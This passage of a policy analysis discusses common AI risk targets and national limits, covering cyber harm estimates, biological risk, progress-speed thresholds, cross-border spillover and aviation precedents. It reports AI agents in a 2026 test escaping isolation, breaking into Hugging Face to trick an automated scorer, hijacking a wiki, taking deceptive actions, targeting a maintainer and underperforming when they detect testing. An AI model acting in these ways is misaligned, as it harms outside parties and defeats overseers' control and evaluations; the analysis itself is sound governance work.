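The lowest threshold probably no longer separates the leading models. By the time of the Kimi K3 evaluation, the strongest American models completed most of the 32 steps on average. If A and B want to treat some leading models differently from others, they need a harder test. For the higher levels, Anterola and colleagues suggest a collection of 1,507 real software flaws, on which the best system in a 2025 study succeeded about 20% of the time. OpenAI reported almost 82% for GPT-5.5, but on a smaller selection of the flaws and with its own software. Governments would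 need to agree on which version of the test to use before a target of 50% meant much.

### What a test result implies about harm

A completion rate can't be compared directly with a threshold like Google DeepMind's, which refers to harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore estimate the yearly damage from each of ten types of attack:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

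The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with the model available and without it, added up over all ten types.

One of the ten types is attacks that hold a large company's systems to ransom. The calculation starts from 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts. It uses the 60% success rate from the simulated attack and a cost of $4 million per success. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The added harm from all ten types is $67.9 billion a year, on top of the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime already costs the world annually.

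A multiplier then adjusts the total for the release condition:

Harm under a release condition = s × harm under public access

| Release condition | Multiplier s | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
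| Internal use only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers depends on who is seeking access. It is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for a government's hackers, who could pose as a legitimate firm. Nobody has measured these multipliers. Anterola and colleagues chose them, along with most of the other inputs, to illustrate the method.

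The test result has little effect on the total because almost three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms, crimes that the calculation does not link to the simulated attack. The estimate for GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, is $55.9 billion. For a model that never completed it, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion. Such a model would be below the lowest cyber threshold, but a government that relied on the dollar estimate would have almost as much reason to restrict it as to restrict Mythos Preview.

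### One target and two national limits

Suppose countries A and B both adopt this scale. A accepts $1 billion a year in added worldwide damage from a model like Mythos Preview, and B accepts $500 million. (A country that counted only the damage at home would choose a different limit.) Dividing each amount by $67.9 billion gives the share of the exposure under public access that each country can allow, which is about 1.5% for A and about 0.74% for B.

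Exposure refers to harm, not to the share of customers who have access. If a developer gave only 1% of its users access, but that group included most of the criminals, exposure would remain high.

On the central estimates, vetted access leaves about 0.47% of the exposure. Although B accepts only half as much harm, both countries would therefore allow vetted customers to use the model, and neither would allow a public service, even with safety filters. They would disagree only about arrangements that fall between their limits, such as looser vetting that left 1% of the exposure.

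The limits move a long way when the inputs change:

| Assumption | Added harm under public access | A's limit ($1 billion) | B's limit ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | 0.74% |
| Cybercrime costs the world $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Cybercrime costs the world $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion | 0.74% | 0.37% |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion | 2.0% | 1.0% |
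| Defensive AI prevents 75% of the added harm from the common crimes | $30.7 billion | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The $500 billion cost comes from a study that gave a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the upper end, vetted access would cause about $630 million in harm, so A would still allow it but B would not. At the lower end, both would allow it easily.

In every row B's limit is half of A's, so the two limits remain comparable even if the dollar estimates are badly wrong. This works only if both countries use the same inputs, so governments that share a dollar target also have to share the calculation. If A believed that cybercrime cost $1 trillion and B believed it cost $100 billion, A would limit exposure to 0.74% and B to 3.7%. A would have the stricter limit even though it accepts twice as much harm.

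The figures for vetting matter at least as much. If vetting let through twice as much harm as assumed, the total would be about $630 million, which A would again accept but B would not. If it let through four times as much, both would have to refuse. To estimate how much harm vetting lets through, auditors would need to know how often criminals pass identity checks, take over customers' accounts, get past safety filters or steal the model itself. Anterola and colleagues expect that some of this information isn't public anywhere.

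The calculation also contains conflicting estimates of the success rate against large companies. The simulated attack suggests 60%, but multiplying estimates for the separate stages of an attack gives only 8.4%, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The total could also be too low, because the calculation adds only a modest percentage to the number of attacks human criminals attempt now, and automated attackers might attempt far more.

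No one could check afterwards whether a country had kept to its limit. Estimates of the global cost of cybercrime differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, so an extra $1 billion could not be detected. Inspectors could check the test score and the vetting, but not how these relate to harm.

Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview exceeds both countries' limits under all but the most extreme of these changes. It does so throughout the range of cybercrime estimates, and would even if defensive AI cancelled out all the added phishing, fraud, simple malware and small-firm ransomware. Governments can be more confident that such a model needs some restriction than they can be about whether vetted access is strict enough.

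### Why the biological estimate fails

The same formula produces no number for biological weapons, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody knows how many attempts to expect, how often they would succeed or how many people would die. Researchers can correct a bad estimate of phishing losses with surveys and police reports, but they have no comparable data for correcting an estimate of biological attacks, however carefully they question experts.

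Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on knowledge. On a test of practical virology, leading models scored about 52% in April 2026, compared with about 22% for human experts. There is much less evidence about the hands-on stages, which are currently the main obstacles.

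Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of managing the hands-on work. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%, and further help with planning could not raise it any more. Almost all novices would still fail at the hands-on work, but the danger would have doubled. Whether this was tolerable would depend on the number of attempts and deaths, which nobody can estimate.

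Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without margins of error, so these differences may be noise. Recent models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may perform worse as a result. Other laboratories cannot repeat the trials because Anthropic has not standardised them.

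With better data, the threshold might be a doubling of the chance of a successful attack, provided the increase came from the hands-on stages. A panel of experts would estimate the AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and show the uncertainty. No panel has yet produced such estimates with a method that several companies accept.

Companies have sometimes dealt with uncertainty about a model's risk by assuming the higher level. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it met that threshold, and Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4. Governments could agree to do the same and require safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out that its model would provide dangerous help. They would then share a burden of proof rather than a numerical target, and each country could decide what evidence was enough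 to meet it.

### A threshold based on the speed of progress

AI that automates AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, but it has no single path to harm that anyone could put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast a company's models improve. The company crosses their threshold when that rate is at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

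This comes from the companies' own thresholds, which are closer than they look. A company would make two years' progress in one year at Anthropic's doubled rate, and 15 months' progress in three months at OpenAI's fivefold rate. Both are a year more progress than usual. The comparison assumes that "several months" in OpenAI's text means three and that both companies measure the normal rate the same way.

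Mythos Preview scored 161 on an index that combines many benchmarks, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 for earlier Claude models. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of five times. But Anthropic had still gained about seven months on that trend, more than half of the extra year that both companies' thresholds imply.

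The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. The trend of 16 points a year comes from only two earlier models, and if it had been half as steep, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. The method also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress is worrying whatever its cause. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, and auditors would need access to its internal models to detect this.

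This threshold fits the two-level design less well than the cyber threshold. It describes a developer's pace, so a country deciding whether to admit a particular model would learn little from it about that model's dangers. The developer's home state could use it to restrict internal research or demand an audit. Host states would mostly depend on the home state to act, and the faster model would already exist by the time anyone noticed the acceleration.

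### How much a threshold should decide

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and do not want a risk threshold to settle any decision automatically. Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to wait until it has seen the test results to decide how much danger is acceptable. But it also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. In the cyber calculation, they could halve the estimated harm from vetted access just by halving its multipliers.

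Most experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* seem to share this caution. On a scale from −2 to 2, they agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14) and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be expressed as numbers (0.62). They wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a strict rule against deploying systems above the threshold (0.00).

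The experts were also worried that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people to set the thresholds (1.08) and tended to oppose leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). The answers date from autumn 2024, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, so the results are weak evidence of what governments elsewhere would accept. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them seem more popular than they are.

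Rough estimates may be good enough for some purposes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. The paper recommends comparing several models, as weather forecasters do, and using their disagreements to learn which assumptions matter. It also warns that many current methods cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be too low. This is a greater problem for a government that wants to declare an AI model safe than for one that wants to know which safeguard to add first.

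A and B could use the cyber test in this way now. They could agree that any model that completes the simulated attack needs a review. They could also agree that vetted access is safer than a filtered public service, which is safer than open weights. Each government would then choose a release condition and publish the inputs it used, so the other could see whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much harm to accept.

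## Which AI harms stay inside the country that sets the limit

Even if country B sets its limit carefully, its citizens may suffer from a model that only country A has released. How often this happens depends on the kind of harm. A wrong decision about housing benefit hurts people in one country, whereas a contagious pathogen could reach every country.

### When local choice works

The argument for national limits is an application of the decentralisation theorem in economics, which Wallace Oates set out in 1972. When people in different places want different things, local governments that each choose for their own residents do at least as well as a central government that gives everyone the same, provided that the effects stay local and central provision is no cheaper.

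The earlier example of a model that suits A but not B fits the theorem only if each country bears its own losses. Suppose criminals who get the model in A can use it against hospitals in B. Some of B's $600 million in yearly losses will then occur whatever B decides. If half of those losses occur anyway, B's restriction is still worthwhile, because it avoids $300 million in losses and gives up $200 million in benefits. If more than two-thirds occur anyway, B would do better to open the model to its own public. B might therefore abandon its limit even though its people are as cautious as before.

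A country that counts only its own losses may also permit too much. Let H be the yearly harm that public access to a model causes worldwide, and a the share of it that falls on the country deciding. Let b be that country's benefit, and g the benefit to everyone else. The country will permit the model when b > aH, but the world as a whole gains only when b + g > H. The country therefore permits a model that does more harm than good whenever

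aH < b < H − g

The country can also make the opposite mistake. If b is below aH but g is very large, it will withhold a model that would have done more good than harm.

Spillover has a similar effect on a limit expressed as an amount of harm. A country that accepts at most L of harm at home can permit this share of the exposure under public access:

e = L / (aH)

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in harm worldwide. If one country bears 5% of that harm, a $1 billion limit on domestic harm would permit just under 30% of the exposure. The same limit on worldwide harm would permit 1.5%, the figure reached earlier for country A. At 30%, the model would cause about $20 billion of harm a year, $19 billion of it in other countries.

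The smaller a country's share of the harm, the more a $1 billion limit permits:

| Country's share of worldwide harm | Exposure permitted | Loosest release condition within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.5% | Vetted customers |
| 2% | 74% | Public service with safety filters |
| 1% | 147% | Public service |
| 0.5% | 295% | Downloadable weights |

A small country would probably choose a limit well below $1 billion. But even if every country's limit were proportional to its share of the harm, each would still permit 29.5%, 20 times as much as the worldwide limit. The dollar estimate is very rough and nobody knows any country's true share, but ignoring foreign harm multiplies the permitted exposure by 1/a regardless of these figures.

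Regulators may undercount the harm at home as well. People reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

### Total effort and the weakest effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. In a storm the water comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch doesn't help. With many other public goods, everyone's efforts add up. The economist Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to global problems. The climate depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's failure. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to stop the virus, Somalia in 1977.

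If an AI harm adds up across countries, a national limit does some good even when other countries do less. If the outcome depends on the country that does least, stricter limits in careful countries add little, and a minimum standard for all countries matters much more. Careful countries also have a reason to help others meet that minimum, as rich countries did when they paid for smallpox vaccination elsewhere. The weakest country may be unable to test a model, like many of the countries Gill described before the Bridgetown summit.

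Few AI harms fit either type exactly. In the earlier example of ten countries, the yearly risks of catastrophe added up, but one lax country contributed most of the total. Google DeepMind similarly says in its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that society will get effective protection only if all relevant organisations provide a similar level of it.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four reasons for international rules as tests: spillover, regulatory arbitrage (companies escaping a rule by moving to a laxer country), governments' uneven capacity to regulate, and the need for systems and rules to work together across borders. Lancieri argues in *AI regulation* that scholars have overlooked strategic behaviour by companies and countries, such as regulatory arbitrage.

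Dennis and colleagues applied their tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international rules for model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and records of where online content comes from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, summarised the work in *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* and recommended national rules or less international involvement for these four areas.

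These results fit the two-level design fairly well, since evaluations and incident reports would belong to the common level and rules on bias to the national one. But the nine areas do not include the decision to release a model, so they do not show who should make it. The mixed result for chips is awkward for the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Trager and colleagues, which both rely partly on withholding chips from countries outside the agreement.

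### Faulty decisions, fraud and manipulation

Six kinds of harm differ in where they fall and in how much a host state can do about them:

| Harm | Where it mostly falls | Can a host state's limit stop it? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or faulty decisions in local services | On the people who use the service | Yes | Often, through appeals and compensation |
| Fraud and manipulation | On a chatbot's own users, or on targets in other countries | Largely for its own users, hardly for attacks from abroad | Sometimes for money, seldom for images |
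| Cyberattack | On victims in any country | Only in part | Usually for damaged systems, not for stolen data |
| Help with biological weapons | Near the attack, or everywhere if the pathogen is contagious | Barely | No |
| Loss of control | Wherever the system can operate | Only on computers in that country | Unknown |
| Harm from models used only inside a laboratory | On outside organisations in any country | No | In part |

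When a tax office uses a biased system, the people it deals with bear nearly all the harm. The Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to pick out claims for checking, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, and the state has been paying compensation. The algorithm was far simpler than a frontier model, but a frontier model in the same office would have hurt the same people. The Netherlands could have stopped using either without asking any other government. Countries still have a reason to share test results, though not a limit, because a fault in a widely used model affects every country that uses it and one regulator may find it first.

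A chatbot can also harm its own users. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors. At that rate, a country with 20 million weekly users would have about 14,000 such users, and it could require safeguards for them whatever other countries did.

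AI can harm people who do not use it. People used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Country B could order xAI to block such requests from users in B, but someone in country A could still make an image of a woman who lives in B, and B could not erase every copy.

Propaganda crosses borders by design. Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles. A linked network of more than 280 websites spread Russian disinformation so that chatbots would learn from it. According to an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. A country cannot stop foreign propagandists from using a model, but it could require chatbots offered there to exclude known propaganda sites.

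### Cyberattacks and access restrictions

Hackers can live in a different country from their victims and from the developer whose model they use. Gomez and colleagues describe how a state-sponsored group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The target countries could not have prevented it by restricting Claude within their own borders. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, but the group gained access anyway.

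Restrictions on ordinary users may not hold for long. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet censorship rose. Some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, so the study does not show how many evaded the block.

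A limit is more likely to hold for hospitals and banks, because regulators can inspect and fine them. Country B can therefore stop its hospitals from connecting a risky model to patient records, which removes one source of danger. It can do much less about criminals, especially those in other countries.

The home state of a closed model (one that runs only on computers the developer controls) has much more power. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, no host state could keep the two models running. But Anthropic also withdrew them from Americans, which suggests that developers find it easier to switch a model off for everyone than to exclude people by nationality.

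The worldwide loss from cyberattacks is mostly the sum of separate losses, so limits in a few home states could reduce it even if other countries did nothing. The reduction would be smaller if attackers could switch to an equally capable model from a country with looser limits. Hospitals can usually restore their systems after an attack, but they can't undo the theft of patient records.

### Open weights across borders

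Publishing a model's weights releases it in every country at once. Country B can still forbid its hospitals to use Moonshot's Kimi K3 and its companies to sell access to it. But Country B cannot stop people abroad from running copies, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can stop them everywhere. The European Commission has the power to recall a model, but a recall would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

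Anterola and colleagues estimate losses from open weights at $135.8 billion a year. A home state that bore 0.5% of this would lose about $680 million, well within a $1 billion limit on domestic harm, while the rest of the world would lose about $135 billion. This is a severe form of the weakest-effort problem, because one permissive home state is enough to allow the release and cannot reverse it afterwards.

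Benefits cross borders as well. An Indian hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model does not need the American government's permission to keep using it, unlike the Indian companies that lost access to Mythos in June. A country that worries about being cut off might reasonably accept some extra risk of attack in exchange for weights that nobody can withdraw.

A common floor could still help, but it would have to apply before release and in every country with a capable developer. Even then, it might only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its own agents did in July. A delay would be useful if software makers used it to fix the flaws such models can find.

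### Biological weapons and loss of control

How far a biological attack spreads depends on the weapon. Ricin, a poison made from castor beans, is not contagious, so an attack with it would mainly hurt people nearby. The cases Gomez and colleagues examined include an alleged ricin plot in India, though nobody has confirmed that AI played a part and the accused already knew some toxicology. A contagious pathogen could reach most countries within weeks, as COVID-19 did in early 2020.

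An attacker might use a model allowed in country A, build a biological weapon in a second country and release it in a third, and no government could reverse the deaths. Country B would gain almost nothing by restricting the model to vetted biologists while the public in A could use it. A lax limit would not cause an attack by itself, because the attacker would need laboratory skill as well as materials, some of which governments can control.

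Evidence about loss of control is thinner. In a June progress report, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to make it appear that they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempt by an agent to gain long-term power.

Gomez and colleagues describe a much smaller incident, in which an AI agent researched and publicly targeted the person in charge of a software project who had rejected its contribution. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the underlying model. A national limit would do little in such a case because the authorities would not know whom to enforce it against. If an agent copied itself to computers in many countries, each government could shut down the copies on its own territory, but those in the least capable or least willing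 country would survive.

### Models used only inside a laboratory

National deployment limits apply only once a developer deploys a model, but in July 2026 a model that OpenAI never meant to release damaged another company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had relaxed the safeguards it uses in public products, and the agents got around the restrictions meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

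METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

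The unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers already had. The attack could have gone ahead even if country B had banned every OpenAI product.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so there is some doubt about the agents' motives and the exact numbers. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. There is little doubt about where the harm fell, because OpenAI's own account agrees with their findings on this point.

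Other laboratories' tests have caused similar trouble. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. According to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, agents linked to OpenAI took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, in spring 2026 and made more than 15,000 edits. The agents used the site to share advice on evaluation tasks, which suggests OpenAI was training or testing them at the time. OpenAI disputes some of the researchers' interpretations.

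European regulators could question the companies after the incidents. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office later judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent requests for information.

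It is unclear whether European law covers such tests. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and several lawyers think it therefore does not cover the July tests. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

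Only the developer and its home state can prevent this kind of harm. A common target could still cover internal models if it took effect when a model reached a certain test score rather than when it was released. Suppose the target is five completions out of ten on the simulated network attack. Once a model reached five, its developer would have to isolate the model more strictly during further tests, even if the developer had no plans to sell it. Mehta's index, which is also meant for internal models, could trigger similar duties.

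### Which incidents call for an international response

Host states need to hear about such incidents soon enough to protect themselves. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The first two screen out cases that AI did not help cause or that existing rules exclude, such as military ones. Under the third, governments would act immediately, without waiting for proof of harm, if a model had helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone had stolen a model's weights, or a developer had lost control of a model.

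The remaining criteria are how severe the harm is, whether it is part of a pattern, whether several countries must act to contain it, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. A near miss can also justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers or countries share.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The espionage with Claude Code qualified immediately, while the ricin plot did not qualify because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users qualified only after the researchers grouped many small harms together. Neither of these two cases reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the result depended on judgement. The researchers had also designed the criteria themselves, and they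 accept that other assessors might decide differently.

The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify immediately, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But the main attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not flag it until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. A duty to report at once would have made little difference during those eight days, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

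Existing laws often apply only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer who notices a theft is unlikely to see what the thieves do next. By the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late for other countries to act.

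Developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems", to the AI Office. The office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but the AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A host state would usually need the developer or its home state to grant that access.

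Some harms have no clear beginning. Chatbot users in many countries are in distress every week, so a rule requiring an international response whenever harm crossed a border would apply all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an abnormal rise in cases instead, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Countries A and B could each decide how large a rise to tolerate, but developers would have to count cases the same way for both.

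## Common targets and national limits in aviation, nuclear power and radiation protection

Aviation, nuclear power and radiation protection have combined international targets with national limits for decades. The harms involved cross borders to very different degrees. A reactor accident can contaminate several countries, while a plane crash mostly kills the people on board, and radioactive gas in a house harms only those who breathe it.

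### Aviation's goal of zero deaths

In its *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets a common goal of no deaths on commercial flights by 2030 and beyond. Member states endorsed the plan in autumn 2025, as Goytia reported in *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety* (2025). The goal is aspirational, and no country faces a penalty for missing it. The plan also has more modest targets, such as reducing the accident rate below the 2021–2025 average by 2028, both worldwide and in each region. Each country then writes its own safety plan, with targets that reflect its own risks.

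Until recently, Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, also required every state to set an "acceptable level of safety performance". This was the closest aviation came to a national risk threshold. Each government chose indicators, such as the number of near-collisions on runways, and the values it wanted to achieve. Governments had to make this choice because absolute safety is out of reach. *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance (ALoSP)* calls it "generally an unachievable and very expensive goal".

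In June 2025, ICAO's council adopted a replacement for this requirement because states had struggled to set an acceptable level. Under the new text, which is due to apply from 26 November 2026, states must choose indicators to measure safety but need targets only "where appropriate" (ICAO, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2025).

Part of the difficulty is probably that fatal accidents are so rare. In 2025 airlines had 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, according to ICAO. A country with that level of risk and 100,000 departures a year would have a fatal accident about once every 90 years. Its government could set the world average as its limit, but it could not tell from crashes whether it was staying within that limit. It would have to rely on less serious events, and ICAO acknowledges that states have had trouble finding meaningful indicators with enough data.

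### The right to differ

Most of aviation's common rules are detailed standards on matters such as pilot training and aircraft maintenance. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires a state that does not follow a standard to notify ICAO of the difference. The state's rule may be stricter than the standard, achieve the same aim by other means, or give less protection. The state should explain its reasons and say when it intends to comply. ICAO describes standards as having "conditional binding force", because a standard binds only states that have not notified ICAO of a difference.

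This is close to guided discretion, but many governments neglect the explanation. ICAO has repeatedly found that notifications are late or out of date. According to the *Global Aviation Safety Plan*, of all the questions ICAO's auditors treat as priorities, states worldwide score lowest on whether they have a process for identifying and publishing their significant differences. A government would probably find it much more awkward to explain why it had allowed a dangerous AI model than to explain a difference in aviation rules, so someone would need to check that governments fulfilled Mehta's proposed duty to give reasons.

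A country that notifies a difference can apply a laxer standard at home, but other countries do not have to accept the aircraft and pilots it certifies under that standard. Under Article 33 of the convention, they must recognise its aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If an aircraft falls short of an international airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs permission to enter another country.

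### Audits and their scores

ICAO has audited 187 of its members since 1999. Its auditors have worked from a list of 790 questions, such as whether the regulator trains its inspectors properly, and they leave out those that don't apply to the country. Each audited country receives a score:

Score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page. The scores measure how well each government oversees aviation and do not count accidents.

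The average across 159 states rose slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. States did best on having an aviation law (78%) and worst on resolving the safety problems they find (57%). The average for resolving problems was 70% in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region and 36% in its West and Central African region. Many countries have evidently copied the common rules into law without being able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues want AI regulators to be audited for the same reason.

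Improvement does not always last, either. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15.

According to an earlier ICAO paper, ICAO once wanted every country that lacked basic oversight to have an effective system by the end of 2017. In later plans, it asked all states to reach an oversight score of 95% by 2030. At the pace of the past decade, the average score would take another 42 years to reach 95%. The latest plan replaces these score targets with narrower ones because the old ones were ineffective and discouraged the weakest states, which knew they could not reach them. By 2028, for example, at least 70% of states should give their regulators enough money, compared with about 68% when ICAO did its analysis.

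The same could happen with AI. If a common target required every government to have its own model-testing institute within two years, countries with few computer security teams might not even start setting one up.

### Bans and downgrades

ICAO does not ground a country's airlines when the country does poorly in an audit, but countries with large aviation markets can restrict them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether countries whose airlines serve the United States oversee aviation to ICAO standards. It assesses each country's regulator rather than individual airlines, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1 and those that do not are in Category 2, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing US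 routes but cannot add new ones.

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. It sent experts to Mexico several times to help resolve the problems, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) notes that earlier research found damage to the aviation sectors of downgraded countries.

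The EU goes further and bans airlines from its airspace. Its list contained 154 airlines in November 2026, including 126 from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission considers inadequate, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). Twelve of the 16 countries are in Africa. Another 22 airlines have Russian certificates, and the Commission banned the other six individually, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026).

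An EU ban on all of a country's airlines can penalise a careful airline for its regulator's weakness, although the European Commission can make exceptions. It has banned all Angolan airlines except two. Banned airlines can sometimes still sell flights to Europe by hiring an approved operator's aircraft and crew.

Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU list from 2006 until June 2026, when the Commission removed them, citing the country's progress (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). Mexico needed a little over two years to regain its American rating. Mexican airlines had a lot of American business at stake and their regulator had American help, while Kyrgyz airlines probably had much less to lose in Europe. The Commission argues that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to stay off the list, which is plausible, though the Commission is judging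 its own policy.

The United States and the EU both measure other countries against ICAO's standards but can reach different decisions. While the United States had Mexico and Malaysia in Category 2, neither was on the EU list. As in the two-level design, the standards are common and each market decides what to do about a country that falls short.

### Whether flying became safer

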